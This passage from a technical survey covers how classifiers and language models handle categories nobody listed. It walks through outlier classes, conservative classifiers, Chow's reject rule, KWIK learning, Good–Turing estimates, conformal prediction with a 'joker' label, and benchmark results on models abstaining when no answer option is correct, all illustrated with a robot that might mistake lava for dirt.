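The experiments closely match the theory. On random inputs scaled up by a factor of 10,000, the method accepted none as familiar, while standard networks accepted at least 99%. The ordinary outlier-trained class falsely accepted anywhere from 0 to 100% of these inputs, depending on the training data and the direction of scaling. On the more realistic test sets, the two kinds of extra class did about equally well. For CIFAR-100, the false acceptance rates were 25.9% with the squared features and 27.5% without, a difference well within the margin of error. Most of the benefit on realistic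 images therefore seems to come from the outliers, which both methods use.

### Making "unknown" the default

In *Open-Category Classification* (2018), alignment researcher Alex Turner objects to treating "unknown" as one more class to learn. First, unknown things don't form a compact group, so training on some of them does little to help a classifier recognize the rest. Second, being unknown is a fact about the classifier's knowledge, not about the object. Lava is unknown to Alice's robot but not to a geologist, and adding it to the list would make it known to the robot without changing the lava.

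The good results with collected outliers suggest that the objection is too strong in practice, because a class can be useful without being compact. But the objection explains why success with one set of novelties is weak evidence of success with another.

Turner proposes to make "unknown" the default and have each known category claim as little territory as possible. In addition to the usual loss $L$ for wrong labels, the classifier pays a penalty $R$ for complexity and a penalty $\hat{V}$ that depends on the share of all possible inputs to which it gives a known label:

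$$L(y, f_\theta(x)) + \lambda_1 R(\theta) + \lambda_2 \hat{V}(f_\theta)$$

The volume penalty alone would favour a contorted region containing only the training examples, while the complexity penalty alone would favour the huge, simple regions of an ordinary classifier. As more examples of dirt arrive near the edge of its region, misclassifying them adds more to the loss, so the region expands. A comment under the post explains that the volume penalty has to be added to the loss, because if it multiplied the loss, the classifier could reduce the product to zero by calling everything unknown.

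The volume is hard to measure because there are about $10^{473{,}000}$ possible colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, and randomly chosen ones almost never show anything recognisable. Turner suggests compressing each image into a short list of numbers and measuring the volume in that smaller space, but gives no experimental results.

Volume may also be the wrong thing to penalise. Nearly all possible images look like static, so a classifier could eliminate almost all the volume it assigns to known classes by labelling static as unknown, and still label every picture of lava as dirt. Compressing the images would help, but as Turner notes, the compressed form must still distinguish unknown inputs from known ones.

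### Conservative classifiers

Jessica Taylor's post *Conservative Classifiers* (2016) avoids using volume by comparing probabilities. Taylor imagines a system that learns moral judgements from ordinary cases and must then decide whether to fill the universe with tiny smiley faces. For each input $x$, the system can use the classifier's answer or give up, perhaps by asking a person, at a fixed cost $k$. The cost $c(x)$ of relying on the classifier is unknown, except that it averages at most 1 on the training data.

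An input that was rare in training could therefore be very costly without raising the average much. In the worst case, all the cost falls on a single input, with $c(x) = 1/p_{\text{train}}(x)$. If the system expects to meet that input with probability $p_{\text{test}}(x)$ and uses the classifier on it with probability $\pi(x)$, the expected cost is $\pi(x)\, p_{\text{test}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$. To keep this below a limit $d$ while using the classifier as often as possible, the system should set

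$$\pi(x) = \min\left\{1,\; d\,\frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}\right\}$$

It then chooses the $d$ that minimises the total worst-case cost, including the cost of giving up.

The rule works well on the Lavaland maps if the robot's sensors can tell the terrains apart. The robot expects dirt and grass in the same ratio as in training, plus 5% of something with strange readings. If the penalty for giving up is more than 1, the best limit is $d = 0.95$. The robot then uses the classifier on all the dirt and grass and never on the lava, whose training probability is zero.

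This requires an accurate forecast of what the robot will meet, including things it has never seen. The rule also responds to any difference between training and use, whether or not it matters. Taylor notes that if each input carried a timestamp, the system would reject nearly every new input, because its timestamp would be later than any in training. The analysis also assumes that the system's decisions don't affect which inputs come next. This is especially a problem for planners, because a robot that drives towards apparent targets chooses its own inputs.

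### The cost of tight categories

Any method that shrinks the known categories will reject some familiar things. Bendale and Boult prove that a suitable threshold can reduce open space risk to zero for some classifiers, but warn that it may leave them little or no ability to recognise new examples of known categories. Fitting the Weibull distribution to more than 20 distances made OpenMax better at rejecting unknown images, but it also rejected more ordinary ones.

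The usual benchmark setting, which accepts 95% of familiar inputs, may reject too many of them for a robot. If each dirt cell independently has a 5% chance of being labeled "unknown", a route across 50 dirt cells has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. A robot that stopped at every cell labeled "unknown" would rarely reach its target.

Rejecting unknowns also reduces accuracy more on some known categories than on others. *GHOST* (2025) compares open-set methods on the easiest and hardest tenths of the known categories. When set to accept fewer unknown inputs as known, the older methods classified sharply fewer inputs correctly. GHOST, which models each category separately, had a smaller drop, including on the hard categories.

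The article *Conservative concept boundary* on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, accepts some loss of this kind. It describes an AI system that watches human players run around in a game and must then design an agent to move a box across a room. The system could make its agent fly, but a conservative design keeps the agent on the ground because the players stayed there. This avoids some unpleasant surprises but also rules out flying when flying would be better.

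### Near and far novelties in recent tests

Recent benchmarks usually report results separately for near novelties, which resemble the known categories, and far novelties, which don't. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç and colleagues, 2026) describes this division in OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark. Researchers still use OpenMax as a baseline, for example in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026).

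*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results for a modern method related to the none-of-the-above class. A model that matches images with text compares each image with "negative texts" as well as with the names of the known categories. *ICONIC-444* (2026) tests a range of detectors on a new collection of 3.1 million images. The table gives the share of novel images that each detector accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

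| Source and detector | Known categories | Near novelties accepted | Far novelties accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | ImageNet | 60.9% (NINCO) | 18.2% (Textures) |
| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | CIFAR-100 | 60.1% (CIFAR-10) | 0.01% (handwritten digits) |
| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | CIFAR-10 | 37.3% (CIFAR-100) | 0.00% (handwritten digits) |
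| *ICONIC-444*, GRAM | ICONIC-444 | 35.7% | 19.8% |
| *ICONIC-444*, VIM | ICONIC-444 | 45.4% | 32.4% |
| *ICONIC-444*, ATS | ICONIC-444 | 66.3% | 48.9% |

Every detector did better on far novelties, but the size of the gap varies a good deal. Results also differ widely between individual ICONIC-444 tests, which the averages don't show.

On ImageNet, part of the gap comes from how the benchmark defines the two groups. According to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), OpenOOD sorts the ImageNet test sets by difficulty for detectors, not strictly by similarity in meaning, so near novelties are harder partly by definition. The CIFAR comparisons don't have this problem, because their groups are divided by meaning and appearance.

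Some "far" test images closely resemble ImageNet photographs. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) measured how similar each image in four traditional far test sets for ImageNet, including Textures, was to its nearest match among 25,000 ImageNet photographs. It set a similarity threshold that 95% of other ImageNet photographs passed, and between 93.7% and 99.3% of the far images passed too. One photograph of an igloo appeared in both ImageNet and a test set. Some of the images that detectors wrongly accept in such tests may therefore be near novelties, or not novel at all.

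Greater distance also doesn't always make detection easy. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) adds a third group of "extreme" novelties to several benchmarks because some detectors still have trouble with them. In ICONIC-444's own extreme group, VIM accepted 15.9% of the images as known, while ATS accepted only 0.8% and GRAM accepted none.

A planner needs much lower rates than these. Suppose a map has 20 lava cells and the classifier's errors are independent. The chance that at least one lava cell is classified as familiar ground is about 98% at the 18.2% rate for Textures, and almost certain at the 60.9% rate for NINCO. It is only 0.2% at the 0.01% rate for handwritten digits, but handwritten digits are easier to tell from animal photographs than lava is from dirt.

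## What can an abstention rule guarantee about outcomes nobody listed?

An abstention rule lets a classifier decline to label a case, usually when a score falls below a threshold. Some of these rules have mathematical guarantees, and a few of those guarantees cover categories that nobody listed, but all of them depend on assumptions. One rule assumes that the list is complete, and another assumes that one of the learner's candidate classifiers labels every case correctly. The guarantees for unlisted categories mostly assume that cases are drawn at random, which is false when a planner chooses them.

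### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the classic rule for when to abstain. Suppose that a right label costs nothing, a wrong label costs 1 and abstaining costs $d$. If the most likely label has probability $p$, giving that label costs $1 - p$ on average. Abstaining is cheaper when $1 - p > d$, so the classifier should abstain when

$$p < 1 - d$$

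If the penalty for abstaining is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the threshold is 0.9. Dalitz (2009) explains in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers* that no other rule with the same error rate abstains less often.

A patch of lava might produce logits of (4, 0, 0). Softmax gives dirt a probability of 0.965, so the robot accepts the label. But that probability is conditional on one of the three labels being right. If there is a 0.5 chance that none of them fits, the chance that the patch is dirt is only $0.5 \times 0.965 \approx 0.48$. The expected loss from answering is then 0.52, more than five times the loss from abstaining.

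If $u$ is the chance that no listed category fits, the robot should answer only when $(1-u)\,p \geq 1-d$. For this patch, $u$ would have to be below about 0.067. The classifier doesn't output $u$, and examples of dirt, grass and targets don't reveal it. Dalitz points out that Chow assumed all the classes and their probabilities were known, which leaves ambiguity as the only reason to abstain.

The same assumption affects another of Chow's results, which is a way to calculate the error rate without knowing any correct labels. If $r(t)$ is the share of inputs on which the classifier abstains when $d = t$, the error rate is

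$$e(t) = \int_0^t r(s)\,ds - t\,r(t)$$

The formula in effect adds up $1 - p$ over all the labels the classifier gives. If the robot labels 100 cells of lava as dirt, each with probability 0.965, the formula predicts 3.5 errors, although all 100 labels are wrong.

Alice could raise the threshold. If an error were 1,000 times as bad as abstaining, the threshold would be 0.999, and the robot would reject this patch. It would also reject a lot of ordinary dirt, and it could still accept lava with extreme readings, since a ReLU network's confidence can approach 1 far from its training data.

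Two later papers improve the rule for listed categories, but neither gives the robot a value for $u$. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and recommends a separate threshold for each class. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) avoids estimating the probabilities, because the rule depends only on which side of the threshold they fall.

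### "Knows What It Knows" learning

A "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learner, which asks a human whenever its remaining candidate rules disagree, has a stronger guarantee. If the true rule is among the candidates, the learner makes no mistakes and abstains only a limited number of times.

*The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) gives a guarantee of no mistakes and at most $|\mathcal{H}| - 1$ abstentions for a finite set $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate rules. The learner abstains only when the remaining rules disagree, so the correct label then eliminates at least one of them, but never the true rule. With 1,000 candidates, the learner can abstain at most 999 times before only the true rule is left.

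This can still require a lot of questions. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes a case in which one input out of $2^n$ is positive and the learner may need $2^n - 1$ examples to be sure which one it is. If Alice's robot had 20 yes-or-no sensors and exactly one combination of readings meant danger, it might have to ask about more than a million combinations.

The more serious problem is that every candidate rule may label lava as dirt, in which case the robot never asks. It also never discovers its mistake, no matter how often it drives over lava, because it sees the correct label only when it abstains. In the MIRI talk, Jessica Taylor calls it unrealistic to assume that the true rule is among the candidates, since the actual universe is too complicated to be one of the learner's hypotheses.

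Taylor suggests a weaker "grain of truth" assumption. The learner starts with a probability $Q(f)$ for each rule $f$ for labelling the inputs, while the unknown true probabilities are $P(f)$. The assumption is that $Q(f) \geq P(f)/k$ for some number $k$, so the learner may badly underestimate the truth but can't rule it out. Early results suggested that a learner could then avoid catastrophic behaviour in at least some settings. However, if Alice's robot gives no probability to any rule with a lava label, and the true rule has one, the assumption fails for every $k$.

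Other researchers drop the requirement that some rule be right. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) treats KWIK as a special case in which mistakes carry an infinite penalty, and studies finite penalties instead. Its guarantees limit regret, which is how much worse the learner does than the best of a set of competitors. A learner can meet these guarantees and still drive into lava if all the competitors do. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) compares the learner with competitors that can abstain regularly and make few mistakes. That is a better standard for Alice, provided that one of the competitors abstains on lava.

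### Estimating how often new categories appear

Statisticians can estimate the average value of $u$ without knowing anything about the missing categories. Suppose a surveyor walks around the site, names the ground in 1,000 random places and is free to use any name. Most records say "dirt" or "grass", but 12 categories, such as ice and broken glass, appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next record belongs to a new category is

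$$\frac{M_1}{n} = \frac{12}{1{,}000} = 1.2\%$$

where $M_1$ is the number of categories seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of records.

To see why this works, we can shuffle the records and look at the last one. Its category is missing from the other 999 records only if that category appears once in the whole log. This is true of 12 of the 1,000 records, so the chance is 12 in 1,000. The next record the surveyor makes should have about the same chance of belonging to a category not yet in the log.

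The estimate works only if the surveyor is free to invent names. If the form allowed only "dirt", "grass" and "target", each label would probably appear many times, so $M_1$ would be zero and so would the estimated probability of a new category. A closed list therefore keeps evidence that it is incomplete out of the records.

The estimate is also only an average. With $u = 0.012$, the patch of lava has an apparent 0.953 chance of being dirt, so Chow's rule still accepts it. Yet a route of 50 independent cells would have about a 45% chance of including a new category. The robot has to combine the average with its sensor readings to know which cell to avoid.

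### Conformal prediction and the joker

Conformal prediction does this by returning a set of labels instead of one. It starts with a score for how strange an input looks with a given label, such as how low a probability the classifier gives that label. For each possible label $y$, it compares the new input's score $S_{\text{new}}$ with the scores $S_i$ of $n$ past records:

$$p(y) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \geq S_{\text{new}}\}}{n+1}$$

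The set contains every label with $p(y) > \alpha$. For example, if 30 of 999 past records look at least as strange as the new patch does with the label "dirt", then $p(\text{dirt}) = 0.031$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the set leaves out "dirt".

The prediction set is guaranteed to contain the true label with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, even if the classifier is inaccurate, as long as the data are exchangeable. This means that every ordering of the past records and the new one is equally likely. The true label's score is then equally likely to take any rank, so if $\alpha = 0.1$, it is among the strangest 10% at most 10% of the time.

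*Classification with Reject Option* turns these sets into an abstention rule for problems with two labels. The classifier answers only if the set has exactly one label. It treats a set with both labels as a sign of ambiguity and an empty set as one of novelty. The answers can be wrong more often than $\alpha$, because sets with both labels are never wrong. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.05 and 1% of sets are empty, 60% have one label and 39% have both. Empty sets are always wrong, so the one-label sets are wrong on the other 4% of inputs, which is $0.04/0.60$, or about 6.7%, of the classifier's answers.

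This analysis assumes that one of the two labels is right. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* that if new categories appear with probability $P(N)$, a standard conformal set may contain the true label with probability as low as $1 - \alpha - P(N)$. This probability can't exceed $1 - P(N)$, because a set of old labels never contains a new one. In one of their examples, half of the new records belong to new categories, so sets designed to contain the true label 90% of the time do so at most 50% of the time.

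They fix this with a "joker", a symbol that stands for every category not yet seen. The set includes the joker unless there is good evidence that the new input belongs to a seen category. To measure that evidence, the method looks at the categories that appear only once in the records, since these are the best available examples of what a new category looks like:

$$\psi_{\text{unseen}} = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{once-seen records that look at least as ordinary as the new input}\}}{n+1}$$

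With the surveyor's 12 once-seen categories, this value ranges from 1/1,001 to 13/1,001. A low value means the new input looks more ordinary than most of the inputs from those categories. The method drops the joker when the value is at most $\alpha_{\text{unseen}}$, unless a second test suggests the category is new. If the second test gives strong evidence of a new category and the first gives none against it, the set contains only the joker.

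If designers fix the error allowances in advance, the guarantee is

$$P(\text{the set contains the true label, or the joker if the label is new}) \;\geq\; 1 - (\alpha_{\text{class}} + \alpha_{\text{unseen}} + \alpha_{\text{seen}})$$

where $\alpha_{\text{class}}$ is the allowance for ordinary mistakes among seen labels and $\alpha_{\text{seen}}$ the allowance for the second test. Xie and colleagues also propose choosing the allowances from the data. This may invalidate the proof, although it worked well in their experiments.

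This guarantee covers unlisted categories, but it can still let the method miss many of the inputs that belong to them. Suppose $\alpha_{\text{unseen}}$ is 0.005. The method then limits the share of all inputs that are from new categories and get no joker to 0.5%. If 1.2% of inputs are from new categories, the method could miss $0.005/0.012$, or about 42%, of those inputs. With $\alpha_{\text{unseen}}$ at 0.012 or more, it could miss all of them without breaking the guarantee.

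The rule is most likely to miss new categories that look familiar. If crusted lava looks more ordinary than all 12 categories seen only once, then $\psi_{\text{unseen}} = 1/1{,}001$ and the set contains only "dirt". Alice would prefer a separate guarantee for each kind of input, but Xie and colleagues note that this is impossible without stronger assumptions or infinite data.

### When a learner can detect novelty at all

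A more ambitious goal is a detector that learns only from familiar examples and still recognises any kind of novelty. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when this is possible in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They call novelty detection learnable in a set of possible worlds if a single algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as we like to the best achievable error rate in every one of them.

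If the set includes all possible worlds, detection isn't learnable, because familiar and novel inputs can overlap. Suppose half of all dirt and half of all lava look exactly alike. The best label for these patches is "dirt" if 1% of the ground is lava, but "unknown" if 90% is. The training data contain no lava, so they are the same in both worlds, and no algorithm can learn from them which label to use.

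Even without overlap, any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and the learner can't tell whether a gap contains more dirt or something new. Fang and colleagues prove that, for standard neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are too many possible images for the result to help much in practice.

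The paper also shows that detection is learnable under suitable conditions when novel inputs always lie at least some fixed distance from familiar ones. It concludes that nobody should expect an algorithm that works everywhere, and it leaves open the general case of novel inputs close to familiar ones. A 2024 extension, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, so choosing a better threshold can't solve the problem.

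Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, think the theory is too pessimistic. They relax the definition of learnability so that the number of examples needed can differ from world to world, with no fixed limit. Detecting unfamiliar inputs then becomes learnable in several cases where it was impossible before, including some in which familiar inputs have a smoothly varying density. But they prove that even under this definition, ruling out overlap is not enough on its own, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

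Their basic method accepts an input only if it isn't novel in any world consistent with the training data. Suppose the robot has just a heat sensor, and Alice assumes that nothing novel comes within 5 degrees of a real dirt temperature. The robot then accepts a reading only if it is within 5 degrees of one in its dirt examples. It will never accept lava, and it will reject less dirt as it collects more examples. But the guarantee against accepting lava depends entirely on Alice's assumption. If crusted lava can have a surface temperature of 30 degrees, like sunlit dirt, the assumption is false and the guarantee fails.

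Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because benchmarks have helpful properties that the theory's worst cases lack. That is plausible, and it is a reason not to rely on benchmark results in a new setting.

### Do detectors answer the right question?

Li and colleagues object more broadly that detectors built on classifiers test whether the features are unusual or the label is uncertain, when they should test whether the input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, the answer depends on how probable the input is among novel things compared with familiar ones. A model of familiar things gives only the second of these probabilities.

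They illustrate this with a single measurement. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0, and novel ones follow a normal distribution centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector with a perfect model of the familiar inputs flags anything far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A detector whose model wrongly centres the familiar inputs on a huge negative number in effect flags high values, and its AUROC is about 0.92, the best possible. If the novel inputs were centred on −2 instead, the best detector would be one whose model wrongly centres the familiar inputs on a huge positive number. Choosing between these detectors therefore requires knowing something about the novel inputs.

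An "unknown" class may miss inputs that don't resemble its training examples. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown". It correctly put bottles and cans in the "unknown" class, since they resemble cups, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. They doubt that designers can collect representative examples of "unknown" for problems such as self-driving cars.

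Training can make a classifier miss even novelties that should be easy to spot. A classifier trained only on X-rays can tell one disease from another without representing the fact that its input is an X-ray. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves that, under an idealised form of training, such a network keeps no information about what kind of image it receives. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that using a separate "teacher" network for detection nearly solves this problem. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the teacher accepted only 1.09% of images from other domains, but it accepted 81.21% of images from unseen classes in the same domain, a problem the paper calls "largely unsolved". Lava beside a dirt path, filmed by the same camera in the same light, would be an unseen class in the same domain.

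Balachandran (2026) gives a partial reply in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, where a detector's apparent failure came from a fault in the test. On a collection of scanned documents, the detector had an AUROC of 0.326, much worse than guessing. The test counted memos as novel even though the training data included memos. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

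But this fault doesn't account for the general problem. A check for it flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of familiar and novel test sets, and that pair seems to be hard rather than faulty. In 19 corrected tests, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of the novelties recognised them with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. This supports Li and colleagues' view that the information is often present, but the detector can't identify which part of it matters.

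### When a planner picks the cases

The Good–Turing estimate and the conformal guarantees apply to an input drawn at random from the same source as the records, but a planner doesn't choose at random. If the robot's label sets are wrong for ten of a map's 100 cells, a randomly chosen cell has a 90% chance of a correct set, which meets a guarantee with $\alpha = 0.1$. But if those ten cells are lava that looks like the nearest target, the planner will choose one of them every time.

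Alice could try to correct for this by lowering $\alpha$. If the planner chooses among $m$ cells, the chance that its choice has a wrong set is at most $m\alpha$, because the chance of an error anywhere on the map is at most $m\alpha$. To limit this bound to 10% on a map of 400 cells, she needs $\alpha = 0.00025$.

The smallest value a conformal test can produce is $1/(n+1)$. With 1,000 records, that is about 0.001, which is above Alice's new threshold, so the method can never exclude a label and every cell gets all of them plus the joker. She would need at least 3,999 records before the method could exclude any label, and about ten million if the planner compared a million possible outcomes. These figures assume the worst case, and she could need fewer records if she knew how the errors were distributed.

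Even this correction depends on the cells on the map resembling those in the records. A planner may look for reward in places nobody recorded, such as the far side of a ridge. Taylor warns in the MIRI talk that strange edge cases will become more common as systems search a wider range of solutions than people would consider. Records of the places people chose to visit provide little evidence of how often those cases occur.

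Some guarantees hold even when a planner searches for exceptions. KWIK learning allows inputs to arrive in any order, so a planner can choose them without causing a mistake, provided that the true rule is among the candidates. The minimum-distance rule is safe for every input it accepts if its distance assumption is true. Both guarantees hold because they rely on knowledge about the world that would rule out a surprise like crusted lava in advance. The statistical methods need less knowledge, but they allow a small share of errors, which a planner may seek out.

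Alice could apply the statistics to the planner's own choices by logging where each of 1,000 trips ended and counting the kinds of ground that appeared only once. If the planner, its reward and the range of maps stayed the same, the next trip would be exchangeable with the earlier ones, and the Good–Turing estimate would apply to it. But the robot would have to survive the first 1,000 trips, and Alice would have to start a new log each time she changed the reward.

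## Do models that judge in words escape the problem?

Alice could replace her terrain classifier with a model that reads and writes ordinary language, which wouldn't need a list of labels. It could describe a photograph of lava as "molten rock, too hot to drive on", although she never mentioned lava. Language models have this kind of knowledge, as Çağatan and Zhao found when models recognised lava on an unexplained map. If a model can describe an outcome nobody anticipated and work out that people would dislike it, closed label spaces may look like a problem of older technology.

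Models that judge in words partly escape the problem, because free text can express novelty and three logits can't. But people often ask such a model to match an image against a list, pick an option or finish with a score, which again limits it to a closed list of answers. A model can refuse to choose from the list, and training makes it refuse more often. Still, leading models tested in 2026 often chose a wrong option when no right one was available, and the wording of the request had a large effect.

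### Vision-language models still choose from a list

A vision-language model turns images and text into lists of numbers, and is trained to give a picture and a matching description similar numbers. To classify a photograph, the user supplies a query list of category names, and the program returns the name whose numbers are most similar to the photograph's. Even if the model can match pictures of lava to the word "lava", the program can't return "lava" unless it is on the query list.

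Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, measured how much this matters by testing six of these classifiers on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They ran each photograph once with all 1,000 category names on the query list and once with its own category removed, so every answer in the second test was wrong. They then checked whether the classifiers' confidence separated these wrong answers from the correct answers in the first test.

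It did so poorly. With the threshold set to keep 95% of the correct answers, only 46.2% to 58.4% of the accepted answers were correct, depending on the classifier. This means that about 53% of the photographs with no right label still got a name from LanguageBind, the best of the six classifiers, and about 69% got one from CLIP. A threshold strict enough to make 95% of accepted answers correct kept less than 12% of the correct answers.

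The test is hard because ImageNet contains more than a hundred dog breeds, so removing one leaves many similar names. But the raw similarity between the photograph and the best-matching name didn't solve the problem either, and was a worse guide than the softmax probability, which depends on all the other names.

When Miller and colleagues added related categories from WordNet, a large database of English words, to the list of names, the classifiers became less accurate on ordinary photographs and worse at detecting a missing label. Each extra name is another chance for a wrong name to score highest. A dictionary also has no single noun for many important outcomes, such as putting a cup on a shelf and breaking a vase on the way.

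The researchers had more success when they added nonsense words such as "braxl" to the labels and had the classifier reject any photograph that matched one of them best. Adding 2,500 random words cut ImageBind's wrong answers in the test without the right label from 50,000 to 22,872, but also lowered its ordinary accuracy from 76.8% to 68.4%. Later methods, such as the one in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, choose the extra words more carefully but still accept many images of unfamiliar things that resemble the known classes.

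*What Remains OOD?* (2026) proposes a different definition of novelty for these models, because users can ask about any concept and a predefined list of categories no longer describes what a model can recognise. It takes an image and the name of a concept the image shows, and counts the concept as novel to a model if the similarity between the two doesn't exceed that model's threshold. By this standard, lava isn't novel to a model that recognises it when asked. But someone has to ask the model about lava, and Alice didn't because she never thought of it.

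### Questions with the right answer removed

A model that writes its own answers doesn't need anyone to supply the word "lava", but it still has to reject a list that contains no right answer. Kim and Jung (2026) tested this in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, using 1,118 mathematics questions from a benchmark with ten options per question. They deleted the correct option and let nine language models reason in writing before choosing one of the others or answering "ABSTAIN". Models lost one point for a wrong choice and none for abstaining. The prompt also told them to abstain if no option was valid.

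The models abstained between 47.8% and 90.1% of the time. GPT-5 abstained in 88.4% of its responses and Claude Sonnet 5 in 79.3%. Some models may have chosen wrongly because they couldn't do the mathematics, so Kim and Jung also looked at the questions that each model had solved every time when the correct option was present. For each of six models, the last two columns of the table give the share of these questions on which it chose a wrong option.

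| Model | Accuracy with the right option present | Abstention after its removal | Wrong choices on solved questions, told only the penalty | Wrong choices on solved questions, told to abstain if no option is valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 96.2% | 90.1% | 31.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 85.6% | 23.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 96.5% | 83.8% | 21.7% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94.1% | 81.1% | 23.4% | 15.5% |
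| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 69.0% | 41.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 47.8% | 75.7% | 45.5% |

The explicit instruction made a large difference, but raising the penalty from half a point to two points changed the rate of wrong choices by at most 1.5 percentage points. An uncertain model should have responded to the larger penalty. If a correct choice earns 4 points and a wrong one loses $c$ points, choosing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds $c/(4+c)$, which is Chow's rule with different point values. The larger penalty raises this threshold from 11% to 33%.

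Mathematics is also an easier subject for models, because they can work out the answer and see that it isn't on the list. On 340 questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 46.5% of the time, compared with 14.4% in mathematics. The comparison is rough, because the two sets differ in other ways, including the number of options.

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with newer models and a useful control. Their benchmark, ArcticAbstain, has 194 questions about findings in Arctic research papers. Each question comes in two versions, both with the option "I abstain from answering". One version also has the correct answer and three wrong ones. In the other, a fourth wrong answer replaces the correct one. Eight models answered each version three times, giving 9,312 responses.

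| Model | Abstention with the right answer present | Abstention with it missing | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | +11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | +2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | +6.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | +10.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | +3.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | +2.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | +1.9 |
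| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | +1.5 |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5.05 points on average, and the change was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1. Astra abstained on 74.1% of the questions whose right answer had been removed, but it also abstained on 63.0% of the control questions, which had a right answer. If half of all questions lack a right answer, an abstention by Astra raises the chance that the answer is missing from 50% to only about 54%. When Sol abstains, the answer is probably missing, but Sol abstains on only about 2% of the questions that lack one.

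These results are much weaker than those in mathematics, probably because the models often didn't know the answers. When the right answer was among the options, Terra, which almost never abstained, picked it only about half the time. A model that doesn't know the right answer will have trouble noticing that it is missing. Some of the questions may also be faulty, since language models wrote and checked them and no Arctic scientist reviewed them.

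A language model should therefore do better with lava, which it knows a lot about, than with an outcome that is new to everyone. Even with lava, it has to compare its own description with the list instead of choosing the nearest option.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gives another reason not to treat frequent abstention as good judgement. Moon asked small open models factual questions under a stated scoring rule that gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and $t$ for abstaining. Under this rule, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above $t$. With $t$ at 0.75, the models abstained 20% of the time on average. Adding an instruction to reply with only their answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that instruction, raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it.

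Misjudging their own chances was only part of the models' trouble. Moon also showed them a candidate answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Larger models do better. According to Moon, the four frontier models in a study by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

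### Rewarding models for abstaining

Developers have usually given models little reason to abstain. Ravikumar (2026) points out in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that a random guess on a four-option benchmark such as MMLU scores 0.25 points on average, while abstaining scores zero. Ravikumar also cites AbstentionBench, a collection of tests on which training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining, on average.

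Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to recognise questions that have no answer. One of their examples defines $x$ and then asks for $x^2 + y$ without defining $y$. The model first learned from worked examples and then from reinforcement learning with these rewards:

| Response | Question has an answer | Question has no answer |
|---|---|---|
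| Correct answer | 1 | not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation of what is missing | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", with a wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |

On the researchers' own test, the model declined 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%. It also correctly explained what was missing in 55.1% of cases, up from 0.6%. Such explanations are more useful than a plain "unknown" label, because one like "this ground is molten, and none of the three labels covers that" would show Alice which category to add.

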